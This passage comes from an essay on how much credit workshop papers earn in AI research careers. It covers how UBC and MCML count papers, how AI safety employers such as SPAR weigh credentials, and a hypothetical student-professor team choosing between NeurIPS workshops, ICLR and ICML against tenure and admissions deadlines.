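The totals aren't comparable either, because the two institutions count repeated papers differently. Three of UBC's 12 workshop papers appeared at two workshops each, and UBC counted each paper once. MCML listed two workshop papers twice and repeated one main-track paper among the workshop papers, so its 88 entries represent at most 85 different papers. The difference is small for a large research centre, but a CV that listed two papers as three entries would inflate the record by half.

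### AI safety employers and funders

Fellows who want to work at an AI safety organisation have very little evidence of how much a workshop paper will help them. There seems to be no published survey of how these organisations weigh workshop papers when they hire, and no major funder appears to have a written rule on them. Most of the MATS scholars mentioned earlier saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field, but their belief doesn't show how employers choose.

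Some indirect evidence comes from SPAR, which tells prospective mentors that many mentors hire participants or invite them back for further projects. SPAR is trying to attract mentors and gives no numbers, but a mentor who has supervised a participant for three months would plausibly rely on that experience more than on a workshop's decision on a paper.

SPAR typically looks for mentors whose research experience matches that of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS scholar, and wants anyone outside its usual categories to have "legible credentials". A workshop paper might be one such credential, but SPAR names MATS and doesn't mention workshops. SPAR, at least, seems to give more weight to having been in a selective fellowship than to where the resulting paper appeared.

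The 2024 MATS extension didn't require a publication, but a draft workshop paper would have helped applicants show a mentor or grantmaker that their project had produced results.

My guess would be that a workshop paper matters most when the employer has never worked with the applicant or the supervisor.

When employers don't know an applicant, they need something they can check quickly. A public paper with named co-authors serves that purpose, even if its acceptance to a workshop proves little.

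### One paper, three authors

Suppose an undergraduate, a doctoral student and an assistant professor spent the summer of 2026 testing whether an attack on one language model's safety training also works on others. By late August they had clear results on two models, enough for a four-page paper. The undergraduate was applying for doctoral programmes in December. The doctoral student needed main-track papers for a thesis and a later job search. The professor was due for a tenure review in 2027 under rules like Georgia's and was one paper short of the eight.

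| Author | Value of the workshop paper | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate | An acceptance before applications are due | Submit to a NeurIPS workshop by 29 August as first author |
| Doctoral student | Comments on the work, but little lasting credit | Test more models, then submit to ICML in January |
| Assistant professor | Nothing towards the eight papers, some evidence of mentoring | Submit to ICLR by 25 September |

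The undergraduate and the professor need decisions by different dates. NeurIPS workshops reply by 29 September. ICLR's decision comes on 16 December, probably after many of the undergraduate's application deadlines, and ICML's comes on 3 May. Georgia asks tenure candidates for a CV by 1 March, before a preliminary vote, and for copies of their papers by 1 August. An ICLR acceptance would arrive in time for both tenure dates, and an ICML acceptance only for the second.

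The rules allow the team to submit to both the workshop and ICLR, but its members have to agree on how to spend September. The professor wants everyone working on the longer paper, the undergraduate has applications to write, and the doctoral student would rather wait until January than send ICLR a rushed paper that will stay public under their names if it is rejected.

Author order is also likely to cause trouble. The undergraduate may have done most of the work in the four-page version, and the doctoral student most of the additional experiments. The two versions can have different first authors if that reflects who did what, but the team should discuss the order before starting the longer one. Author order matters less to the professor. Colorado Springs, for example, ignores it for most purposes, and its top research rating requires five papers with either the candidate or one of the candidate's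 students as first author.

Under Colorado Springs' rules, the professor might also be tempted to choose an archival workshop such as BlackboxNLP. A paper there would clearly count as a refereed publication for the professor and give the undergraduate a permanent record. But it would stop the doctoral student from sending the same results to a main track, the best outlet for a thesis chapter. To object, the doctoral student would have to argue with their own supervisor.

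The best plan for this team is probably to submit the short version to a non-archival workshop in August, with the undergraduate leading, and to let the doctoral student decide whether the longer version is ready for ICLR. The professor may lose a few months, but a professor who needs one more paper usually has other projects, and this is the undergraduate's only one.

### Should workshop papers earn credit?

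The case for crediting workshop papers is strongest for people early in their careers. A workshop paper shows that someone turned an idea into a readable result by a deadline, which many fellows never manage. They may also have gained useful criticism, contacts in the field and a supervisor who can write a detailed reference letter. A committee that recognises only main-track papers will favour applicants who had a well-funded laboratory and a year to spend on research.

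The main objection to counting workshop papers is the behaviour it would encourage. Amato and colleagues suspect that counting publications contributes to plagiarism, papers with only incremental results, and submissions written largely by AI. Dettmers complains that even undergraduates now have to optimise their paper counts to get into graduate school. If every workshop acceptance earned a little credit, the quickest way to improve a CV would be to write more four-page papers, and workshops that already struggle to find careful reviewers would have to get them reviewed. A good result would also earn credit twice, first as a workshop paper and then as a conference paper.

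These are convincing reasons not to count workshop papers, but they don't justify ignoring the work. A committee can treat a workshop paper as work in progress, as Friedman and Schneider suggest for early reviews, and give it weight until a longer version replaces it. That would help the undergraduate, who has nothing else to show, and make almost no difference to the professor. Because someone would have to read the papers, it would also remove most of the reward for submitting six at once.

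An admissions committee with hundreds of applications may have little time to read papers. Applicants can link to the paper and add a sentence on which experiments they ran themselves. Amato and colleagues suggest contribution statements of this kind for researchers in large interdisciplinary teams, and these statements would be just as useful for a fellow who was one of four authors.
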